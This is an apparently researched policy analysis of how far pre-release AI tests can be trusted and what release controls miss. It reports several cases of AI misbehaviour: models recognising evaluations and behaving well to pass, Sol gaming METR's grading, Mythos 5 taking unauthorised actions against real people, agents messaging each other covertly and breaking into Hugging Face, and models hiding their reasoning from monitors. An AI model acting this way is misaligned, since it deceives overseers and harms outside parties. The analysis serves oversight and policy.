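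## How far can tests done before release be trusted?

A regulator with the power to block a release would still have to rely on test results, which can be wrong in two ways. A false alarm delays a useful model, but the developer has a strong incentive to check the result and correct it. A false negative, where testers miss a danger, may be discovered only when somebody gets hurt. Most known sources of error tend to produce false negatives.

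### Weak elicitation and tests that are too easy

Testers underestimate a model if they fail to draw out its full ability. The Chrome exploit that an outsider got from Sol shows how much the results can depend on the set-up.

Outside evaluators often have less access to a model than its developer does. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, explain that testing the commercial product alone is not enough to show the upper limit of a model's abilities. The product's safeguards hide some abilities, and rate limits may keep evaluators from making enough attempts. The best remedy is to give evaluators a version that does not refuse, with the classifiers off and the reasoning visible. They can then see whether the model declined a task, gave up early or tried hard and failed.

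Evaluators can go further by fine-tuning the model, which means training it briefly on solved examples of a task, and then testing it again. If the score rises sharply, the model probably had most of the ability already, since a few examples rarely teach a difficult skill from nothing. The same check can expose a model that has been underperforming on purpose. But testers cannot be sure they have found the model's full ability, so thresholds still need a safety margin.

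A test can also be too easy to tell strong models apart, as OpenAI's capture-the-flag challenges were by the time of Sol. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) notes that the same has happened to Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research. The company still rates the risk from automated research as low, but with noticeably less confidence.

Evaluators then fall back on indirect measures, which have their own errors. METR, the nonprofit evaluator, used Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks to study how fast the company's models were improving. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR estimated that scores had grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate. Other analysis choices gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including other developers' models gave 1.4.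 The estimate therefore depends partly on how the analyst handles the data.

Tasks without a fixed ceiling are a better remedy. For its June 2026 progress report, METR (2026) used eight open-ended challenges, ranging from hacking METR's own infrastructure to working out how to mimic sunlight. It also used MirrorCode, a benchmark in which agents recreate complex programs without seeing the source code. Some of the tasks that agents can now complete would take people weeks. But such tasks are expensive to build and run, and a handful of them cannot give a reliable success rate.

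### Models that recognise a test

A behavioural test assumes that the model behaves the same way when nobody is testing it. This assumption fails if the model notices something artificial, such as a suspiciously tidy task or an invented company, and responds by behaving well.

Training may encourage this. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) summarises the group's earlier work with OpenAI, which found that models' awareness of evaluation and oversight affects their behaviour. That work also found that as reinforcement learning (training by reward) progresses, models can increasingly favour what a grader prefers over what the user asked for. A model rewarded by graders can benefit from detecting whether one is present. METR (2026), which evaluated Sol before release, reported that the model showed substantial awareness of its situation and reasoned about the test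 environment.

In 9 of 43 runs of UK AISI's hacking tests, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Newer models behaved better. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about whether this was because of improved training or because the models knew they were being evaluated. Repeating the same test cannot settle the question, because both explanations predict good results in the test, though only improved training predicts good behaviour elsewhere.

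A rough calculation with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose an evaluator initially thinks there is a 10% chance that a model would seriously misbehave in use, and that a well-behaved model fails the test by accident 1% of the time. If the test would expose a bad model nine times out of ten, a clean result lowers the 10% to about 1%. But if a bad model recognises the test and behaves well four times out of five, the chance that the model is bad after a clean result is

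(0.1 × 0.8) ÷ (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.99) ≈ 8%

An evaluator learns very little from a test that the model recognises. Running the test a hundred times would not help much, because a model that recognised it once will probably recognise it again.

The simplest remedy is to build tests from real work. OpenAI did this by replaying past conversations, and Sol very rarely seemed to suspect it was being tested. Evaluators can also look for signs of recognition in the model's written reasoning or internal activity, and watch how it behaves when employees use it inside the company. None of these methods is complete. A model may recognise a test without writing anything about it, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes. In December 2026 UK AISI reported that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee.

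Sol cheated and concealed misbehaviour in fairly obvious ways, and OpenAI's monitoring caught incidents of this kind. METR took this as a sign that the company would probably notice worse tendencies too. METR said that it could become more worried if a future model showed far fewer faults, because that model might have learned to evade detection. So a developer cannot treat a falling number of incidents as proof of progress unless it can also show that it has not become worse at detecting them.

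### Tests that differ from real use

In a typical hacking test, the model works in a closed environment on a task the tester chose, whereas customers connect models to their own files and tools and may work with them for weeks. Ziosi and colleagues point out that a frontier model's abilities depend on its prompts, its tools and the systems around it, and that methods for anticipating misuse are still immature.

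UK AISI's tests of Mythos 5 revealed as much as they did partly because the model had internet access, which was then standard in the institute's hacking tests. In a sealed network, the model could not have tried to deceive a real software maintainer, and the results would have looked cleaner. The institute was right to stop giving models internet access by default, since strangers had not agreed to take part in the experiment, but the change also makes the tests less like real use. A detailed imitation of the internet would restore some realism, but it is costly to build and gives the model another chance to notice that its surroundings are fake.

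Safeguards can also fail in ways that no launch test covers. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic disclosed a gap in its classifiers that had gone unnoticed for eleven months, and retroactively raised its assessment of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons. The remedy is to keep testing the live service, including every route customers use to reach the model. Staged release also helps, because the first few hundred users reveal problems while the developer can still limit the damage.

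### Why Sol scored anywhere from 11 to over 270 hours

METR mainly measures a model's ability by its 50% time horizon, which is how long a person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* describes the test as more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day.

Sol often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task prohibited. In one case, it hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests that would grade its work. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in Sol than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same basic set-up. The estimate of Sol's ability depended on how METR scored the attempts in which it cheated.

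| How METR scores a cheating attempt | Estimated time horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all: it discards the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | Over 270 hours | Too far beyond the tasks to be reliable |

The top of the middle range, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

An invented example shows how a scoring rule can change the result so much. Suppose a model completes 90% of one-hour tasks and then makes ten attempts at 16-hour tasks. It succeeds on three without cheating, fails three without cheating, and cheats on four. Its success rate on the long tasks is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the testers discard those attempts, and 70% if cheating counts as success.

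METR fits a curve to the success rates to estimate a time horizon. The log-odds of success, ln(p ÷ (1 − p)), fall by a fixed amount each time the task length doubles, and they reach zero where the model succeeds half the time. In the example, they start at ln 9, or about 2.2, and the task length doubles four times between one hour and 16 hours.

- **Cheating counts as failure.** The log-odds fall to −0.85 at 16 hours, which is 0.76 per doubling. They reach zero after 2.9 doublings, for a time horizon of about 7 hours.
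- **The testers discard the attempts.** The success rate at 16 hours is exactly 50%, so the time horizon is 16 hours.
- **Cheating counts as success.** The log-odds fall only to 0.85, or 0.34 per doubling. They reach zero after about 6.5 doublings, for a time horizon of roughly 90 hours.

Four disputed attempts are enough to move the estimate from 7 hours to 90. The higher figure is also a guess about tasks nearly six times longer than any the model attempted. METR had the same difficulty with Sol, because METR's longest tasks take about a day.

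None of the three methods of scoring attempts that involve cheating is clearly correct. Counting them as failures is a reasonable default, but it may understate the ability of a model that took a shortcut when it could have solved the task honestly. Counting them as successes treats exploiting a flaw in the test as if it were doing the task, although a tester interested in hacking ability might well want to credit that skill. Discarding them left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks.

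Instead of these numbers, METR relied on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, and judged that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models. The conclusion was probably right, but the trend is weak evidence for a release decision, because checks before release are partly meant to catch a model that departs from the trend.

Testers should choose the scoring rule before the test, publish the result under each reasonable alternative, and repair and repeat any task that the model exploited. They should also vary the prompts and the exact wording of the instructions, which METR believes can influence how often a model cheats. If a law set a threshold at, say, 40 hours, Sol would be below it on METR's standard method and above it on the other two. The law would have to specify how to score cheating, or the developer would choose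 the method that let it release the model.

### What evaluators can do with more time and access

Outside evaluators often get only days to test a model. According to Charnock and colleagues, Apollo Research and UK AISI each had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. That is long enough to run existing automated tests and to look for jailbreaks, which UK AISI often found in Sol within hours. But it leaves little time to find a bug in a test, fix it and run the test again.

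The US early-access scheme allows up to 30 days, usually 21 or 22 of them working days, which roughly matches the 20 working days that the EU's Code recommends. In that time, evaluators can adapt their tests to the model, run attacks that last several days and check whether the developer's fixes work. More computers let a tester run many attempts at once, but they only partly compensate for a short deadline. If each round of a test takes three days and depends on the results of the last, a tester can complete only one round in five days, compared with up to ten in 30.

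The access evaluators get matters as much as the time they have. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access and match them to the Code's three standards for "appropriate" access.

| Level | What the evaluator can use | When Charnock and colleagues think it may suit |
|---|---|---|
| AL1, black-box | The model's answers, sometimes with its visible reasoning, and minimal information about the model | A minor update, or a new model with low systemic risk |
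| AL2, grey-box | Some of the model's internals, such as the probability it gives each possible next word, and substantial information | A release with a significant jump in capability |
| AL3, white-box | All of the model's internals, with the ability to fine-tune it, and comprehensive information | A step-change in capability, or a release decision that depends on the results |

By the last criterion, a true release gate requires AL3. METR had less access to Sol than that. OpenAI gave METR the final model, a "railfree" version without the usual restrictions, Sol's raw reasoning, a guide to the company's coding software and answers to a questionnaire. METR's list of what it received does not include access to Sol's internals or the ability to fine-tune the model.

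Each kind of extra access helps testers avoid a different error. Testing a model without its safeguards shows what someone who jailbreaks it could do, and fine-tuning it also approximates what a thief could do with stolen weights. Seeing the probabilities the model assigns to its possible outputs helps testers measure rare behaviour. If a model gives a certain dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts, a tester who sees only its answers would need about 7,000 attempts for an even chance of seeing it once. A tester who can see the probabilities can calculate the chance of that exact answer without waiting for it to appear.

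Access to internal documents can change the conclusion without any new test. In a public report in August, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic put its central estimate just below two in the private version and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher, though it thought the estimate more likely too high than too low. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. These figures matter because Anthropic's threshold for automated research refers to a doubling of the pace of AI progress. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low, but thought it plausible that Anthropic had already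 crossed its early-warning threshold.

Developers have good reasons to be careful about letting outside evaluators fine-tune a model and study its classifiers. Evaluators with this access learn how to defeat those safeguards, and those who work for several companies may unintentionally carry secrets between them. Charnock and colleagues think developers can manage most of the danger with methods that other industries already use, such as temporary accounts, on-site document rooms and a liaison who handles the evaluators' requests. These precautions take staff time, but this costs little compared with training a frontier model. For the most dangerous models, it makes sense to have evaluators work on the developer's premises so that nothing sensitive has to leave.

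### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Outside reviewers can also check the developer's argument. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, and METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version.

In October, METR published a second review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). It examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July, there was a low risk of its models causing a catastrophe by acting against their developers' intentions. The reviewers' best guess was that the claim was correct, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to the safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that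 its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples left out of the public version led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The structure of Anthropic's argument helps explain why METR could agree with the conclusion and still find the report inadequate. Anthropic rates unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment as "very unlikely". It supports this with four narrower claims, based on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately adversarial training, the training of the current models, and an alignment assessment. In each claim, Anthropic rates misalignment as only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

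Several moderate pieces of evidence can add up to a strong case if they are independent. But a model that hides its intentions well could distort the alignment assessment, and an earlier model with the same skill might have left the company with a falsely reassuring record. Because both pieces of evidence could fail for the same reason, they make a weaker case together than two independent pieces would.

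The October verdict is also temporary, because it depends mainly on Anthropic's models having limited capabilities, and the models are improving quickly. The company will increasingly have to rely on its monitoring and alignment training, the parts of the case that METR found least convincing.

### Who controls what evaluators publish

Even a good evaluation does little for the public if the developer can suppress the result. To test Sol, METR signed a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its report. METR had an informal understanding that the staff would check only for confidential information, and METR did not change its conclusions. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, and METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

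Anthropic had the right to veto publication of the October review or redact any part of it. Jurkovic and colleagues say that the company redacted nothing and that their conclusions stayed the same. Since the review criticised Anthropic sharply, this is evidence of restraint. However, the public never sees vetoed reviews, so published reviews cannot show how often companies use this right.

Both companies have since let evaluators work inside their offices. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that METR staff would get employee-like access and publish their risk assessments, which Anthropic cannot veto. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four groups for a similar pilot: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce (a research lab that studies AI behaviour) and Goodfire (a company that studies models' internal workings). They publish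 independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. The table compares three of the arrangements, with details from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| Evaluator and company | Size or length | What the evaluator examines | Terms of publication |
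|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people | Risks across the company, using its internal tools and equipment | METR publishes; Anthropic can require redactions of certain sensitive findings |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Whether models try to subvert their own alignment or control, during training, evaluations and internal use | Apollo publishes reports and may explain publicly what limits it worked under |
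| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests detect behaviour such as deception | Transluce reports to the company and the public |

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access, but the pilot appeared much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* reported on 4 December that the restrictions might prevent Apollo from reaching a definite finding. If so, Apollo's right to describe its limits means readers will at least know that limited access was the reason, and will not mistake an inconclusive result for evidence that the models are safe.

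An evaluator's right to publish can be less useful when the developer redacts the evidence. METR studied how fast Anthropic was improving its models, spending eleven weeks at the company from August to October with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff and interviewing about fifteen employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it made the redactions to protect information that could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

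Anthropic's reason for the redactions is credible, since publishing a faster way to build AI would hardly make anyone safer, but the loss is still serious. Six weeks earlier, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, had argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible, because there are no settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control of AI. Cotra wanted outside scientists to form their own views and to tell careful evaluators from overly friendly ones. With most of the best evidence redacted, those scientists have to trust METR's judgement on this question. A government body with the power to read the unredacted version could check that judgement for them without revealing the details to competitors.

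Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argued that it is not, because METR has too few staff and is too close to the people it assesses. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges noted that accountants with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

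The criticism of METR's independence is fair as a general rule, but METR took no payment from Anthropic for the autumn study and has repeatedly criticised the company's reports, which is some evidence of independence. Gyges' other objection, that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has, is harder to answer. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that some bank regulators place inside banks. Banks cannot remove those supervisors, but Anthropic could end METR's access, and only a law could make the comparison accurate.

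Legal authority and access would not be enough without competent evaluators. Irene Solaiman, now head of policy at Hugging Face, said that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. Repeatable tests would also reduce the need to trust any one evaluator, because another could check the work.

### What a good or bad result can support

Bad results are generally easier to interpret than good ones. One success is enough to prove that a model has an ability, and bad behaviour is informative even when the test often misses it. In the earlier example, a bad model fails the test one time in five, so a clean result lowered the chance that the model was bad only from 10% to 8%. A failure would raise that chance to about 69%, because a well-behaved model fails only one time in a hundred.

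A bad test result is a sound reason to delay a release, narrow it or add safeguards. But a regulator cannot tell from the result alone how much harm the release would do, because people may already be able to do the same things without the model, and the testers may have had help that ordinary users lack. If a developer trains away the failure, the repaired model needs a new test, since it may have learned to recognise the old one.

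A good result supports a claim about a particular version of the model, with particular tools, after a certain amount of effort by the evaluators. If they removed the safeguards, fine-tuned the model and used a hard enough test, a good result is decent evidence that the model lacks the tested ability for now. That may justify widening access one step while the developer can still reverse it. A few days of black-box testing would be a poor basis for publishing the weights. Evidence that a model behaves well deserves less weight than evidence that it lacks an ability, because a model might behave well only because it recognises the test, whereas it will fail at something it cannot do whether or not it recognises the test.

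Tests before release leave some questions unanswered, whatever their results. METR considers it impossible for traditional pre-release testing to confirm that models aren't just getting better at evading a company's monitoring, because that requires deep access to the company's internal systems. Test results also don't settle how much risk the public should accept, and testers cannot anticipate every tool or technique that people will later combine with the model.

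METR now considers periodic assessments of a whole company more promising than assessments of one model at release. Periodic assessments give evaluators time to study the company's monitoring, training and internal incidents, which change more slowly than its models. But a company could train and release a much more capable model between assessments. A regulator would therefore still need quick capability tests for each major release, and the power to postpone the launch if a model turned out to be much more capable than those the last assessment covered.

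## What does control over release miss, and what does it cost?

Even perfectly reliable tests before each launch would not cover the weeks or months when a company uses a model only internally. They would also miss theft, later changes to the model, and equally capable models from developers outside the regulator's reach. Holding a model back also has downsides, some of which affect the people the delay is meant to protect.

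### Models that stay inside the company

*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) says that Anthropic's staff had access to Claude Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before its launch. Some models are never released. Axios reported in August 2026 that Anthropic was using an unreleased model "heavily" for coding and generating data, and had no plans to release it (*Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*).

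Internal versions of a model often have fewer safeguards and more access than released ones. In *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, Kwon and Casper (2026) describe "helpful-only" models, which developers build to comply with any request, and internal agents that can read private code or start training runs. Delaney and colleagues worry that such a model might misbehave on its own, or that an employee might misuse or steal it. In either case, the model or the employee could tamper with the training of the next model, which could then pass its own release tests and carry the damage to the public.

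In November, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cited more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside the two companies. They said both companies had unreleased models that were far more powerful than their public ones and were difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted to stop training new models. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", that the company might slow down or hold back, and that it had already delayed training a recent model to improve security.

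The sources are anonymous, and the article gives no test results showing how hard the models are to contain. But Anthropic's reply is right about the proposed solution. Using a model only internally would keep it away from criminals among the public but would not stop it from escaping during testing, as one had already done at OpenAI in July.

### The OpenAI incident of July 2026

The main model in that incident had not been released. OpenAI (2026) described it as an "internal-only research prototype" that was never intended for the public. The incident also involved GPT-5.6 Sol, which went on general release on 9 July, while the incident was under way. But the copies of Sol in the test ran with fewer safeguards than the public version, so customers were not using the system involved in the incident.

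According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the trouble began during training in May, when agents that were supposed to work separately found ways to leave each other messages and reach the internet. An internal team noticed some of this in late May, but the leaders who handled a related outage in early July did not understand its significance. OpenAI then resumed its hacking tests. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks, and agents stuck on these tasks looked for answers on other companies' systems. They broke into Hugging Face, which disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, three days before OpenAI's own security alert.

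A rule that applied only at release would never have covered the main model. It might even have added to the danger, because OpenAI runs such tests with safeguards reduced, partly to decide what safeguards a released model needs. A law that requires developers to test dangerous abilities should therefore also set conditions for containing the model during the test. Like OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, Meta's had hacked real systems during testing before deployment, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

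Existing laws only partly cover internal use. California and New York require large developers to review their safety measures before using a frontier model "extensively" inside the company, but Kwon and Casper point out that neither law defines the word. The regular summaries that developers send to the state need not include the underlying test data. In the EU, Kwon and Casper think the AI Act covers most models that a company puts to work internally, because it applies to AI systems supplied "for own use". This partly answers the lawyers who doubt the Act's reach, but it is unclear whether the argument extends to a model still in testing. Even on their reading, a developer must provide the detailed Model Report only when it puts a model on the market. Officials can demand more information, but only about models they know exist.

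### Stolen weights

A thief who copies a model's weights gets the model whether or not a regulator has approved its release. Delaney and colleagues judge that outsiders would find an internal model no easier to steal than a public one, and possibly harder, but an internal model becomes a more attractive target as the gap between internal and public models grows. Employees and contractors are a particular concern because they already have some of the access a thief needs.

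Security requirements should therefore start while the model is in training, and depend on what it can do rather than on whether the company plans to sell it. The EU's Code partly does this by requiring signatories to guard against insiders and against models that copy themselves out. After the July incident, OpenAI shut down and encrypted its prototype and cut off researchers' access to it. This protects the weights well, but it can't be done with a model that staff use every day.

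A narrower release makes distillation harder. Congress has a separate proposal on distillation, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026. *Scaling Securely*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, lists the proposal among its subjects.

### What should count as a new model?

After release, developers continue to train models, connect them to new tools and let them run for longer, and customers add their own tools. Kwon and Casper describe a model that a company assesses in January and then adjusts daily through February. By March its abilities may be substantially different, even though no single adjustment was large enough to require a new disclosure under the company's own criteria. Their example is about internal models, which change most freely, but the same can happen to a hosted product.

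Suppose a developer repeats its full review only when an update raises the model's success rate on a hacking test by more than 5% relative to the previous version. Each of 20 updates raises it by 2%. None triggers a review, but together they multiply the success rate by 1.02²⁰, or about 1.49, so a model that began at 40% would succeed 59% of the time. If the developer instead compared each version with the last fully reviewed one, the third update would trigger a new review.

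A test score is not enough on its own, because the same weights can behave very differently in different surroundings. When OpenAI added ChatGPT's usual instructions and supporting software to its July benchmark, the models' tendency to attack the infrastructure could fall by a factor of more than 100. The thing to review is therefore the whole system, including its tools, permissions and safeguards. A sensible rule would require a new review when any of the following happens:

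- Quick tests show that a dangerous ability has risen by a set margin since the last full review.
- The model gets significant new tools or permissions, or much more computing power for each task.
- The developer loosens a safeguard or gives access to a new group of users.
- A fixed period, such as six months, has passed.

The EU's Code already treats extra tools and computing power as reasons to update a Model Report. Kwon and Casper say its weakness is that the developer decides whether a change has "materially undermined" its earlier case for safety. Setting the margin in advance would leave less room for argument. Fully reviewing every small update would be impractical, but a developer could run the quick tests automatically.

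None of this works for open weights, because other people can change the model without the developer knowing.

### Rivals and open models

A gate in one country also does little about a model published in another. The best open-weight models are Chinese, and they are some months behind the best closed ones. How many months depends on the measure:

| Source | What it compared | Estimated lag of open models |
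|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Hacking ability of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 through most of 2025 |
| CAISI | Overall ability of GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| Epoch AI | An index of many benchmarks, from January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |

The first estimate comes from UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, notes that the gap was somewhat longer on extended attacks than on the institute's 70 narrower tests. CAISI found GLM-5.2, made by the Chinese company Z.ai, similar to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025. The third figure comes from the research group Epoch AI.

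These gaps are short given how little computing power the Chinese companies have. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing power in 2025 as the Chinese developers Z.ai and MiniMax combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026).

Even when the general lag is short, the lag on the most dangerous tasks can be longer. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, came out in July. In their joint *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), UK AISI and CAISI found it much weaker at hacking than the strongest recent models. TechInformed reports that in 41 tasks on the JavaScript engine that Chrome uses, Kimi K3 never got its own code to run, while the strongest models did so in 20 on average. But its safeguards did not stop it from trying. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found it more reliable in long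 attacks than earlier open models. It had also begun to solve challenges in a suite where every publicly tested model scored zero at the end of 2025 and closed models had their first successes only in early 2026.

Falling prices make the problem worse. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score drops about 13-fold a year. If that holds for hacking, an attack that needs $10,000 of computing today would need about $770 in a year and $59 in two. An ability that only governments and large criminal groups can afford at first would soon become cheap. Defenders' scans would become cheaper at the same rate, which is one reason it matters who uses the ability first.

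### What six months are worth

If an equally capable open model will be released in six months, withholding a model can keep its abilities from attackers for six months at most. The benefit of that delay depends on how defenders use it.

Suppose, using invented figures, that attackers with unrestricted use of a new model could do $100 million of damage a month, and that this damage falls in proportion as defenders fix software flaws. An equally capable open model arrives after six months, whatever the developer does. The developer chooses only who gets its own model during those six months. After that, attackers have unrestricted use, and defenders, who can also use the open model, fix 20% of the remaining flaws each month. Monthly damage therefore falls by 20% each month, and the total after the open model arrives is five times the damage in the first month after its arrival (1 ÷ 0.2).

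| Access in the first six months | Flaws fixed per month | Damage in those months | Flaws left at the end | Damage afterwards | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody outside the company | 3% | $0 | 83% | $416 million | $416 million |
| Vetted defenders only | 15% | $0 | 38% | $189 million | $189 million |
| Everyone, with safeguards that stop 90% of misuse | 20% | $37 million | 26% | $131 million | $168 million |

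Complete secrecy does worst by a wide margin, because attackers eventually get an equally capable model and defenders have hardly prepared. General access comes out slightly ahead of restricted access here because it lets more defenders fix flaws, but if the safeguards stopped only 80% of misuse, its total would rise to $205 million and restricted access would be better. To justify either choice, a developer needs evidence of how much misuse the safeguards stop and how much faster software gets fixed when more people have the model.

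Assuming that the open model arrives on schedule may be too pessimistic. If its makers rely on distilling the closed model, a later or narrower release could slow them down as well. Open models may also trail by a year or more at writing exploits, as Kimi K3's score of zero out of 41 suggests, which would give the developer more time.

A six-month delay helps much less against a biological weapon, because nobody can patch the human immune system in that time. The delay would only postpone the danger unless people used it to prepare. Governments, for example, could make DNA suppliers check their orders more carefully.

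### Who pays for caution

Defenders can suffer when a developer restricts its best hacking tools. When OpenAI's own agents attacked Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face contained the attack with its own open-source models. OpenAI has a programme that gives trusted defenders special access, but it added Hugging Face only after the attack. Hugging Face is one of the world's best-known AI platforms, and smaller organisations are even less likely to be included in such programmes.

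Scientists also lose out if companies keep such models internal, because the companies' own staff will decide which problems the models are used to solve. Mills reports that an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had failed to prove for more than 150 years. Mills mentions a compromise in which companies offer products for science, mathematics or business without giving out the model itself. This would share some of the benefits, but outside researchers could not examine the underlying model for faults.

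Control over release affects ordinary customers mainly through refusals and uncertainty, and users of Fable 5 experienced both in June. In Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026), the investor Mark Pincus, who has stakes in both OpenAI and Anthropic, supported clear regulation but said "it's hard to build when there's a moving target". Published rules and time limits would address his complaint without weakening the safety requirements.

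Controls on release may also push customers to foreign or open models with weaker safeguards. This is more likely than American companies launching their models abroad, which would not easily free them from American law. Rivals at home can also fill a gap quickly. OpenAI announced a deal for classified networks within hours of the Defense Department cutting its use of Claude in a dispute over military uses, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026). That dispute concerned terms of use rather than a release, but the commercial pressure is the same.

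Perhaps the most serious drawback is the effect on internal use. Strict requirements make a model harder to release but leave the company free to use it for its own research, where it may be more useful. Delaney and colleagues expect companies to become reluctant to release models that speed up AI research, because those models might help competitors. A government that controlled only release would give companies another reason to keep their strongest models internal, where outsiders can see the least.

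### Controls that do not depend on release

Monitoring can cover a model both before and after release. OpenAI calculated that the system it was running by August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This probably overstates the system's performance somewhat, because OpenAI had improved its monitors using what it learned from the incident. The method also depends largely on reading the model's reasoning, and Mills' sources said that the most advanced internal models sometimes hid theirs or gave a cover story. Still, OpenAI had not been running its monitors on those tests, and fixing that did not require new science. According to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026), the new monitoring requires about 20% extra computing. By November, OpenAI was monitoring all internal uses that involved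 tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026).

Incident reporting takes fewer resources but comes later. Kwon and Casper observe that regulators learn from it about failures but not about the normal operations that led to them. A legal deadline for reporting the July break-in would not have helped much, because Hugging Face made it public before OpenAI knew its agents were responsible. A duty to report near misses would have been more useful. The unauthorised internet access in late May harmed nobody outside the company, but reporting it might have led someone senior to ask what it meant, about six weeks before the break-in.

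A check before internal use would come earlier still. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Delaney and colleagues, 2026) proposes that developers write a risk report whenever they start using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally. For misbehaviour by the model, the report would cover means (what it can do), motive (whether tests or past incidents suggest it would do harm) and opportunity (what its permissions and the company's monitoring would let it do). OpenAI's prototype would have raised concerns on all three, because it was very good at hacking, its cheating had grown more elaborate during training, and nobody was monitoring its reasoning in the tests. The report would pay special attention to "privileged tasks", such as producing training data or evaluating other models, where a fault could spread to later systems.

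OpenAI itself went further in September, arguing in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning. The July incident supports this earlier check, because the agents were already breaking out of their restrictions in May, when the model was still in training. A practical version would tie a model's permissions to the evidence so far. A half-trained model could work in a sealed environment, and staff would connect it to the internet or to important company code only after it had passed the relevant tests. For now, a developer that skips these steps faces little more than embarrassment, so a legislature would have to make them compulsory and let inspectors confirm that companies follow them.

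Controlling the release of rival models requires agreement between countries. Anthropic has warned that without a global coordination mechanism, companies and governments will face hard decisions about safety under competitive pressure, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks*. The British and American institutes tested Kimi K3 together before Moonshot was due to publish its weights, but neither had authority over the company, and it published them.

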